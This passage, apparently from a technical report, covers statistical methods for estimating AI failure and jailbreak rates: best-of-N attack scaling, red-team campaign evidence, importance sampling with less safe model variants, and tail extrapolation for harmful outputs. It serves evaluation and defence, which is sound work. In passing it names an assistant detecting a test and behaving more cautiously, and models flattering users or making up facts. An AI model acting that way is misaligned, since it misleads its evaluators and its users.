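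The weighted average therefore predicts the failure rate only if attackers keep their habits. Using the worst class's rate instead requires no weights, but the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the attacks. Splitting a class can only raise the highest rate or leave it unchanged, and the finest possible division has one wording in each class.

Estimating the weighted average and bounding the worst class also require different test plans. In the bank's example, Neyman allocation for the weighted average would give the weakest class about 11% of the trials. An evaluator who wants to bound the worst class, without knowing in advance which one it is, should give each class the same number of trials.

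### Classes that nobody listed

A stratified estimate leaves out any class of attack that isn't on the evaluator's list. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of 210 benchmarks tested only predefined risks, and that just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. A random sample can at least show how much of the population falls outside the list.

The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working on the German Enigma code in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use the same idea when they catch animals at random and want to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species they have not yet seen. The estimate is:

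number of classes seen exactly once / number of draws

If a class makes up a share q of the population, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n draws is n × q(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is almost the same as q(1 − q)^n, the chance that the first n draws all miss the class and the next one finds it. Summing q(1 − q)^(n−1) over all classes gives the expected Good-Turing estimate, and summing q(1 − q)^n gives the probability that the next draw finds a new class, so the estimate is close to that probability on average.

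Suppose the bank draws 2,000 attacks at random from a complete record, and six classes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen class is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. If the assistant failed on every such attack, unseen classes would add 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which could be more than all the listed classes add together.

The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any population if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. With 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, the bound is about 16 percentage points in either direction. The evaluator also knows little about the failure rates of classes seen only a few times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to cover situations that have appeared too rarely to judge reliably.

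Software testers adopted the method for fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many randomly altered inputs to other software to make it crash. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the tested program as a species. In one example, 447 paths had appeared only once after 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about one in 140,000. Twelve hours later it was about one in 1.3 million. No input had crashed the program, and a first crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also estimated upper limits on the chance of a crash. They apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

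In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to failures by bounding the probability that the next trial will produce a kind of failure not seen before. The bound is anytime-valid, meaning it holds whenever the evaluator stops testing. It relies on the fact that this probability can only fall as the evaluator records more kinds of failure.

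Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this share had fallen below 10%. Their bound was tighter than the Good-Turing bounds they compared it with.

The result depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. A developer might call a failure new if none of the existing fixes would have prevented it. If the definition is so narrow that every failure is new, longer testing never lowers the probability. The method also ignores severity. Li and colleagues note that if an event is too rare to detect and its harm could be unlimited, no sampling method can limit the expected harm.

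Neither method works for attacks that an evaluator picks by hand. If the evaluator writes one attack for each of 20 classes, every class appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 20/20, or 100%. If the evaluator writes ten attacks for each class, no class appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. Both figures result from the evaluator's plan and give no information about what attackers outside the test might try. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a test that oversamples some tasks, but only if the evaluator knows how much more or less likely each task was to be drawn than in real use.

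## What does an adaptive search for failures measure?

An adaptive search can prove that a system has a weakness and show how much effort it takes to find one. But the searcher chooses each attack based on the results of earlier attempts, so the share of attempts that succeed is not the failure rate for any stated population of attacks.

Suppose a thief tries 20 wordings on the bank's assistant, and only the last one works. If the thief stops there, 5% of the attempts have succeeded. If the thief sends that last wording another 20 times and it works every time, the share rises to 53%, although the assistant has not changed.

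The same problem affects public contests. In one run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to get AI agents to do something harmful and hide it from the user. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. That rate depends on how participants divided their attempts among the 13 models and the scenarios, how much they learned along the way, and whether they moved on after a success. The attempts were also far from independent, because each participant made almost 600 on average.

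Searching can break a defence that looks strong on fixed tests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts but failed on 12 of 100 harmful goals when the attacker had 100 attempts at each.

### The chance of success in k attempts

Let θ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds with one particular wording. If the attacker keeps sending that wording, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − θ)^k. Averaging over the wordings the attacker might have started with gives:

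success in k attempts = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k]

E is the average over the population. The same formula works for goals, with θ as the chance that one attempt reaches a particular goal.

Putting the mean rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead would overstate the attacker's chances whenever the wordings' success rates, θ, differ. After a few unsuccessful attempts, the attacker probably has one of the weaker wordings, so the next attempt's chance of working is below p. The chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − θ)^k, is a convex function of θ, so its average is at least as high as its value at the mean, p. For the bank's five wordings, the gap is small at ten attempts but grows quickly with more.

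| Attempts | Attacker keeps one random wording | Shortcut using the 1% mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 28% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 52% | more than 99.9% |

The shortcut is correct for an attacker who picks a wording at random before every attempt. So an evaluator who reports a success rate for k attempts has to say what the attacker changes between attempts and what stays the same.

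Published results show a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The shortcut would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. The shortcut would give practically 100% for 200 attempts. In both cases, the most likely explanation is that some targets were much harder than others, although dependence between attempts could also contribute.

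Two defences can therefore have very different failure rates per attempt but similar failure rates over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared the defence that stopped 99.8% of attempts with one that stopped 95.6%. Over 100 attempts per goal, the first defence failed on 12 goals and the second on 10. More attacks got past the second defence, but they were concentrated on fewer goals.

### Using stored trials

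An evaluator who has already run many trials of each goal can estimate success in k attempts without running more. For a goal with b stored trials, s of them successful, the estimate is:

1 − C(b − s, k)/C(b, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all sets of k stored trials that contain no success. Each set of k trials is a fair sample of k attempts, so the estimate is unbiased. The evaluator calculates it for each goal and averages the results. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimate needs at least k trials of every goal.

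With one success in ten trials, for example, half of all sets of five of those trials include the success, so the estimated chance of success in five attempts is 50%. Substituting the observed rate of 10% for θ in 1 − (1 − θ)^5 gives only 41%. This second method treats each goal's observed rate as exact, and its estimates are too low on average. Its worst errors come from goals with no successes, for which it predicts a zero chance however many attempts the attacker makes. Pooling all goals into one mean rate overstates the risk instead.

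Stored trials also give a measure of effort. If b trials with s successes were put in random order, the first success would on average be at position (b + 1)/(s + 1). For the bank's wording E, with 45 successes in 1,000 trials, that is about the 22nd attempt, and for wording D, with four, it is about the 200th. Wordings A and B never worked, so this figure can't be calculated for them. Zhang and colleagues report the median over goals with at least one success, which leaves out the hardest goals and makes the search look easier than it was.

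Zhang and colleagues also warn that the stored trials have to be different attempts. In one part of their experiment, they had sent a fixed text to a model whose randomness they had switched off, so the 100 trials of each goal were one attempt repeated. They turned the randomness back on and ran everything again. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal to catch this mistake. The median in their main results after the repair was 97 to 100 distinct responses per 100 trials. A low count does not always indicate a mistake, because a defence that blocks an attack may return the same refusal every time.

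### Predicting success over many more attempts

With 100 trials per goal, the stored-trial estimate covers at most 100 attempts. Extending it requires a model of how θ varies between goals, especially those where no attempt has yet succeeded.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why very hard goals matter so much. For any one goal, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts, k, increases. Across a set of goals, however, the share with no successful attempt often shrinks only as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. This happens when the distribution of θ, the success rate per attempt, has a particular shape near zero, with enough very hard goals to dominate the average once the easier ones have succeeded. The paper found the exponential pattern on individual goals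 in data on 159 harmful requests and 128 maths problems. For one Llama model, attacks succeeded on every harmful request within the testing budget. That model had no such group of very hard goals, and the overall success rate against it rose faster than a power law would predict.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. After N attempts, the share of goals still unbroken is then approximately:

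[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The speed depends on α. A small α means that many goals have rates close to zero, so extra attempts break new goals only slowly. (One passage in the paper states the opposite, but it contradicts the formula.)

To make a forecast, the evaluator runs n attempts on each goal, estimates α from the number of successes per goal, and scales up the observed result:

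share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

If 25% of goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, about 11% (25% × 10^−0.37) should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, which gives a predicted success rate of about 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They ran 10,000 trials of each request to establish the true rates, then used 100 of those trials to predict success at 1,000 attempts. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The abstract and the average of the 12 published results both give 1.66, but the introduction gives 1.25.

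The baseline was easy to beat because it treats each request's observed rate as exact, so its predictions tend to be too low. In a more demanding comparison, Kazdan and colleagues tested a similar Beta model against two established forecasting methods, and the Beta model's predictions were the closest. One of the established methods, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The researchers also gave more trials to the goals with the fewest successes, because over hundreds of attempts it makes almost no difference whether an easy goal's θ is 25% or 75%.

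Feng and colleagues also used SABER to predict, from 200 trials per request, how many attempts it would take to break 95% of the requests in three of the combinations. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

These forecasts have limits that matter for safety. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in only 9 of the 12 combinations. SABER's predictions were more often too low than too high, and in the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. SABER also assumes that attacks on every goal eventually succeed. If some never do, the success rate levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model that allows for this. Above all, the method assumes independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude searches in which each attempt builds on earlier ones, so neither forecast covers a skilled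 attacker who learns from failed attempts. Forecasts for requests outside the test need other methods.

Fitting such a model doesn't require many trials per goal. In a simulation with a budget of 10,000 trials, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of α from about ten trials on each of 1,000 goals.

### Rankings can reverse as attempts increase

Feng and colleagues tested two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini whose ranking by success rate changed with the number of attempts. According to the fitted distributions, the first method succeeded on about 27% of single attempts and the second on about 15%. By 15 attempts, the second had overtaken the first, and at 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the first. The first method had an α of only 0.16, meaning that it worked easily on some requests and hardly ever on others, so repeated attempts helped it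 less than the second, which had an α of 0.37.

Giving attack methods the same number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between them. Nguyen and colleagues first allowed one method up to 25 responses per goal and another only one. On the model Vicuna, the first method led by 32 percentage points. When they allowed both methods five responses, the first trailed by 50 points. They had also reduced the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change.

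Readers can see a reversal like this only if rates are reported for more than one number of attempts. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5.

### Best, mean and combined rates

Researchers often publish a search method's result only for its most effective settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured what this leaves out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They ran one search method on 100 harmful requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model, using three prompt templates, each with one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average was 39.7%. With three rounds of refinement, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests, a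 figure known as the union rate.

Maple and colleagues argue that the union rate is higher than the best single template's rate because different templates work on different requests. Their data cannot establish this, because using three templates also triples the number of searches. With three rounds, the templates' individual success rates were 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes had been independent, the union rate would have been 93%, slightly more than they found. Running the best template three times might have done as well as running all three once, and without that comparison the benefit of variety is unknown. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone proposing a new attack show that it beats repeating the plain request.

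The mean has a different weakness because it depends on which settings the researchers tested. With another method, Maple and colleagues tried 36 configurations on the same model. The best succeeded on 81% of requests, the mean was 16% and the union was 100%. Six of the configurations shared the same value for one setting and averaged 66%, while the other 30 averaged 6%. Testing fewer of the ineffective values would have produced a much higher mean. The 16% would be a population rate only if real attackers chose their settings in the same proportions as the researchers.

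### Why the best variant needs a retest

The highest rate in a search is also partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 variants ten times each, and every one has a true failure rate of 10%. A single variant has a 7.0% chance of producing at least three failures in ten trials. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.070)^50 = 97%

The evaluator would almost certainly find a variant that appears to work at least 30% of the time, even though its true rate is 10%. The chance that some variant reaches 40% or more is 47%. The exact 95% interval for four failures in ten trials starts at 12%, so it would exclude the true rate. The interval is valid for a variant chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because it had the highest observed rate among 50.

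The relative error can be larger when failures are rare. If an evaluator tests 1,000 variants 100 times each and all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 99% chance that the highest observed rate will be at least 2%, or 20 times the true rate.

The solution is to choose a variant from the search results, keep its text unchanged, and estimate its failure rate only from a number of new trials set in advance. In the example with 50 variants, 100 new trials of the winner would produce about ten failures on average, and its apparent advantage would disappear. Selection also favours variants whose responses the judge wrongly marked as failures, so the new trials need careful grading too.

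A retest gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen variant, but the most dangerous variant may be one that the evaluator rejected or never tried. The average failure rate of several variants selected this way doesn't represent the whole attack class either, because the evaluator picked them for being effective.

Requiring a success to repeat every time would be too strict, because it would discard real but infrequent failures. *The Great Pretender* counts an attack as successful only if all k repeats succeed, which estimates the average of θ^k. This measures reliability reasonably well, but the bank's wording E, with a rate of 4.5%, would succeed three times in a row only about once in 11,000 tries. Counting failures in 100 fresh trials of wording E would detect at least one about 99% of the time.

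### When an unsuccessful search is evidence of safety

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to break an AI system failed, and concludes that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still have got through. The rule of three, which would give an upper bound of 0.05%, doesn't apply here because people in a public challenge choose their own attacks and may learn from one another.

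Kaur solves this by counting a whole campaign as one trial, even if the tester makes 100 attempts and adapts each one to the last response. Each new trial must use a different operator or random seed and start without anything carried over from earlier ones. If ten independent campaigns all find nothing, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds is 26%, whether each contained 100 attempts or 10,000.

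The evidence can still be strong if the campaigns are good at telling unsafe models from safe ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds on an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on one with an acceptably low risk. For n unsuccessful campaigns, the likelihood ratio is:

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

The table applies this to Kaur's examples, which use invented rates. The last column assumes the evaluator initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

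| q₁, success on unsafe models | q₀, success on safe models | Unsuccessful campaigns | Reduction in odds that the model is unsafe | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9-fold | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5-fold | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6-fold | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | none | 50% |

If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful run is stronger evidence of safety than five unsuccessful campaigns that each break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Campaigns of the second kind find nothing on 10% of unsafe models and 15% of safe ones, so finding nothing reveals little about the model under test. A report that gave only the success rate on unsafe models would make both kinds of campaign look equally useful. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to match the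 one campaign of the first kind, if the test had to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

A campaign can succeed on an acceptably safe model because the model can still fail on rare occasions, and a persistent attacker may find one. If a campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 on an unsafe model and 0.85 on a safe one, a success raises the odds that the model is unsafe by only 6%. The effort required can be more informative. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1% of independent attempts and a safe one on 0.1%. A first success on the tenth attempt is about nine times as likely at the unsafe rate as at the safe one. A first success around the 255th attempt is about equally likely at either rate, and a later one is more likely at the safe rate. Attempts within an adaptive campaign are not independent, so this calculation doesn't apply directly, but an evaluator can compare the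 effort with what similar campaigns needed on other models.

To measure q₁, evaluators need a reference model they already know is unsafe. The bank could weaken a copy of its assistant and see how often independent campaigns find the weakness. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

A small number of reference campaigns leaves q₁ uncertain. If nine out of ten succeed, the observed rate is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is only 61%. With that lower bound and a q₀ of 0.1, one unsuccessful campaign against the real assistant would reduce the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of nine. The rate on safe models, q₀, is even harder to measure, because the evaluator needs models whose risk is already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀ when no good estimate exists, which errs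 toward giving an unsuccessful search too little weight.

The reference model's weaknesses must also be about as hard to find as the real model's. If the bank's planted weakness is unusually obvious, the campaigns will look more effective than they are. They will also look too effective if the real assistant detects the test and behaves more cautiously than the reference copy did.

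## Can very rare rates be estimated without millions of trials?

An evaluator can estimate a very rare failure rate from a few thousand trials, but only by knowing or assuming something about which inputs cause failures. The evaluator can oversample inputs that are likely to cause failures and correct for this afterwards, or extrapolate from the most dangerous inputs in a small sample. Without such knowledge or assumptions, bounding the rate below p still takes about 3/p trials with no failures.

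### Sampling where failures are likely

Let P(z) be the probability of drawing input z from the target population, and let g(z) be the chance that one trial of z fails. The failure rate is the average of g over the population:

μ = Σ P(z) × g(z)

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, that favours likely failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(z) leaves the sum unchanged:

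μ = Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × g(z)

The sum is now an average over draws from Q, so the evaluator counts each failure as P(z)/Q(z) instead of 1, adds up these weights and divides by the number of trials. If Q draws an input 50 times as often as P does, each failure on that input counts as 1/50. The result is correct on average, but the evaluator has to know P(z)/Q(z) for every input that causes a failure. That is possible for wordings generated from a template with known probabilities, but not for attacks that a tester made up.

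Q must also assign a nonzero probability to every input that can fail, which is known as the support condition. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the failing inputs that have zero probability under Q, however many trials the evaluator runs, and the evaluator can't detect this omission from the data.

The variance of a single weighted trial is:

Σ P(z)² × g(z)/Q(z) − μ²

The variance of the estimate is smallest when Q(z) is proportional to P(z) × √g(z). For rare failures, Neyman allocation uses the same square root to divide trials among strata. If every input either always fails or never fails, the ideal Q is the target population without the inputs that never fail. Every trial would then fail with a weight of μ, so one trial would give the exact failure rate. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing the answer, but a rough approximation can still save many trials.

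Suppose 1% of inputs fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, so the overall rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random trials, the evaluator expects one failure, and the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate. If half the trials come from the risky 1%, the expected number of failures rises to 50. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, which is again 0.1%. The standard error falls to 0.014 percentage points, and the variance falls 53-fold.

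### Failures outside the risky region

Now suppose the other 99% of inputs also fail about 0.1% of the time. They add as many failures to the population as the risky 1% does, so the true overall rate is 0.2%. The evaluator doesn't know this and uses the same plan. About 500 trials fall outside the risky region, and each failure there has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The table shows the likely results if the risky region produces its expected 50 failures.

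| Failures found outside the risky region | Chance | Estimated rate | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.10% | 0.07% to 0.13% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.30% | below 0% to 0.69% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.50% | below 0% to 1.04% |

The estimate is still correct on average, but the most likely result is half the true rate, with an interval that excludes the true rate. This result also looks the most precise, because the evaluator calculates the interval from the observed failures, and it is narrow when the failures that cause most of the variance are missing.

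In this case, the plan's true variance equals that of random sampling, so the 53-fold gain disappears. Even the best split, with about 9% of trials in the risky region, would reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.7. Importance sampling saves many trials only when failures are concentrated and the evaluator has found the region where they occur.

### Learning where to sample

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) learned the sampling distribution from the models' failures. They turned school maths problems into nine templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and the trial counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was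 tied.

The failures were often highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of the Qwen model's failures came from problems with a single cup of water, which the model tended to convert into teaspoons for no reason.

To find such patterns automatically, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which looks for the distribution closest to the ideal one among those of a simple form. It works as follows:

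1. Start with a distribution in which all values of each name or number are equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems and record the failures. The batches ranged from 500 to 100,000 problems.
3. Weight each failure by P(z)/Q(z), then calculate what share of the weighted failures involves each value.
4. Move the distribution a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the batch had no failures, leave it unchanged.
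5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix the learned distribution with the original one, and use the mixture for importance sampling.

Suppose one value appears in 10% of problems but 86% of failures. After ten rounds, the method would draw that value about 60% of the time.

The last step, defensive sampling, protects the estimate when the learned distribution gives some failures too little probability. If the original distribution makes up a share λ of the mixture, no weight can exceed 1/λ, so the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of random sampling. Kim and colleagues tried shares of 10%, 30% and 50%.

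The gain is the number of trials that uniform sampling needs, divided by the number the paper's method needs for an equally narrow interval. Gains ranged from about 1 (no saving) to 156, but no other pairing of model and template exceeded about 17. With a 10% share of ordinary draws, the median of the 52 published gains is 2.8.

The largest gain also depended on the majority vote. For that model and template, the gain was 1.06 with four answers per problem, 2.75 with eight and 156 with 16. Voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves those that a model makes consistently, so failures become more concentrated. Voting makes sense for maths, but not for testing whether the bank's assistant leaks a balance, because even one leak in 16 answers counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting, or when a model fails often and for many different reasons.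 On a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, the method gave no gain.

The published gains are probably higher than an evaluator would get in practice. Kim and colleagues took the most efficient combinations of batch size and trial count and kept only those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repeated tests. They could check this because they had already estimated the true rate from a large store of answers. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't use this check to discard settings that give misleading intervals.

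The method also learns each name or number separately. If a model failed only when two numbers were equal, every value of each number could be equally common among the failures, and the method would learn nothing.

Rare failures are hardest to learn from because the first batch is an ordinary random sample. At a failure rate of 0.001%, a batch of 500 problems has only a 0.5% chance of containing any failures. Kim and colleagues left out pairs of models and templates with too few failures for a reliable estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also describes training a model to find failures as a rare-event problem, because ordinary sampling produces about one failure per 1/p runs, where p is the failure rate.

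### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues avoided waiting for the first failure by changing the model instead of the inputs. For each request, they wanted to know how often repeated answers from the original model would be harmful. They sampled answers from a less safe version, made by altering the model's internal activity, and gave each harmful answer the weight:

probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the less safe version

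A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so both parts of the weight can be calculated exactly.

Making the altered model as unsafe as possible could make the estimate unreliable, because small differences at each token multiply over a long answer. If the altered model makes each token 5% more likely, a 200-token answer gets a weight of about 1/17,000. Answers closer to the original's style get far larger weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to alter the model. They could also blend the altered model with the original, so that every possible answer keeps some chance of selection. On every model, the version they chose had a lower error than the alternatives they compared.

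Across five models and 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

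As in the rewriting experiment, 10,000 direct samples are too few to check the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers, although an efficient method is most useful for those requests.

The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it mainly refuses less often, it may expose harmful answers that refusals normally block, but not harm that occurs when the original model misunderstands a request. Blending in the original model keeps such failures possible but doesn't make them much more common. The method also needs a judge that reliably recognises harm and access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), which outside evaluators of commercial systems usually lack.

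### Approaching a rare failure in steps

If failures vary in severity, an evaluator can estimate the rate of the worst ones in stages, starting with milder ones. This method, called multilevel splitting, expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce a fairly long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and so on for four stages. The probability of reaching the last stage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

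Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to answers that run far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. They tried 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the most severe responses, which set a severity cut-off. They then made small changes to these prompts to produce 900 new ones, accepting a change only if the response still met the cut-off. Then they raised the cut-off and repeated the process. Each additional stage takes 900 trials and can reach failures ten times rarer, so the number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p.

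If the prompts at each stage were independent, four stages totaling 3,700 trials would estimate a 1 in 10,000 probability with a relative standard error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 278,000 trials for the same precision. The real saving is smaller because prompts descended from the same survivor resemble one another.

The method needs only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, Eshra and colleagues estimated that about 1 prompt in 3,000 produced at least 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the figure was 1 in 76. The prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure based on a small language model, so these are not rates for ordinary users. Replacing that small model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Direct sampling agreed with the method's average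 estimate in four configurations, and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

This approach depends on a severity score that rises as responses get closer to failure. Length is an easy score to use, but an assistant may go straight from a firm refusal to giving out a full bank balance. Without milder responses to show which attacks are close to working, the evaluator has no intermediate stage to select from. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related method within a single answer. It keeps the original model but uses more of the samples to continue partial answers that look informative.

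### Estimating failures that no search can find

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already set out the general problem of estimating a probability too small for random sampling. They used tiny language models and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

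Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that fails. They therefore also tested activation extrapolation, which fits a statistical model to the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would produce the rare output. One version splits the activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. In their tests, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling.

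*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which extrapolation should work better than searching for inputs that produce the rare output. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string. Finding an input that produces one particular string is practically impossible, but estimating how often that string appears is easy because the outputs behave as if they were random. An evaluator would need a similarly good reason to trust a statistical model of an AI system's failures.

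Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling over inputs often estimated the rarest events' probabilities as zero. The version of activation extrapolation that assumes independence avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu proposed a splitting method that was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. This extrapolation method did better when underestimates counted much more, as they might for a catastrophic failure.

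### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

Jones and colleagues use a sample of requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of a much larger number of future requests will be. They base the forecast on the sampled requests most likely to produce a harmful answer. SABER instead forecasts the effect of more attempts at the same goals.

The method assumes that the logarithm of the worst request's probability follows a power law as the number of requests grows. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests have a harmful-answer probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in rarity has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The forecast assumes that the exponent keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase:

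| Number of requests | Forecast probability for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability in the sample, p, to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score. They then fit a line to the points for the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, predicts that the high end of this plot will be nearly straight for a broad family of distributions.

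Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

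| Quantity forecast | Average error of the method | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a danger threshold, from 1,000 requests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which suggests that some of the others missed by several powers of ten. Underestimates are usually the more dangerous error for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

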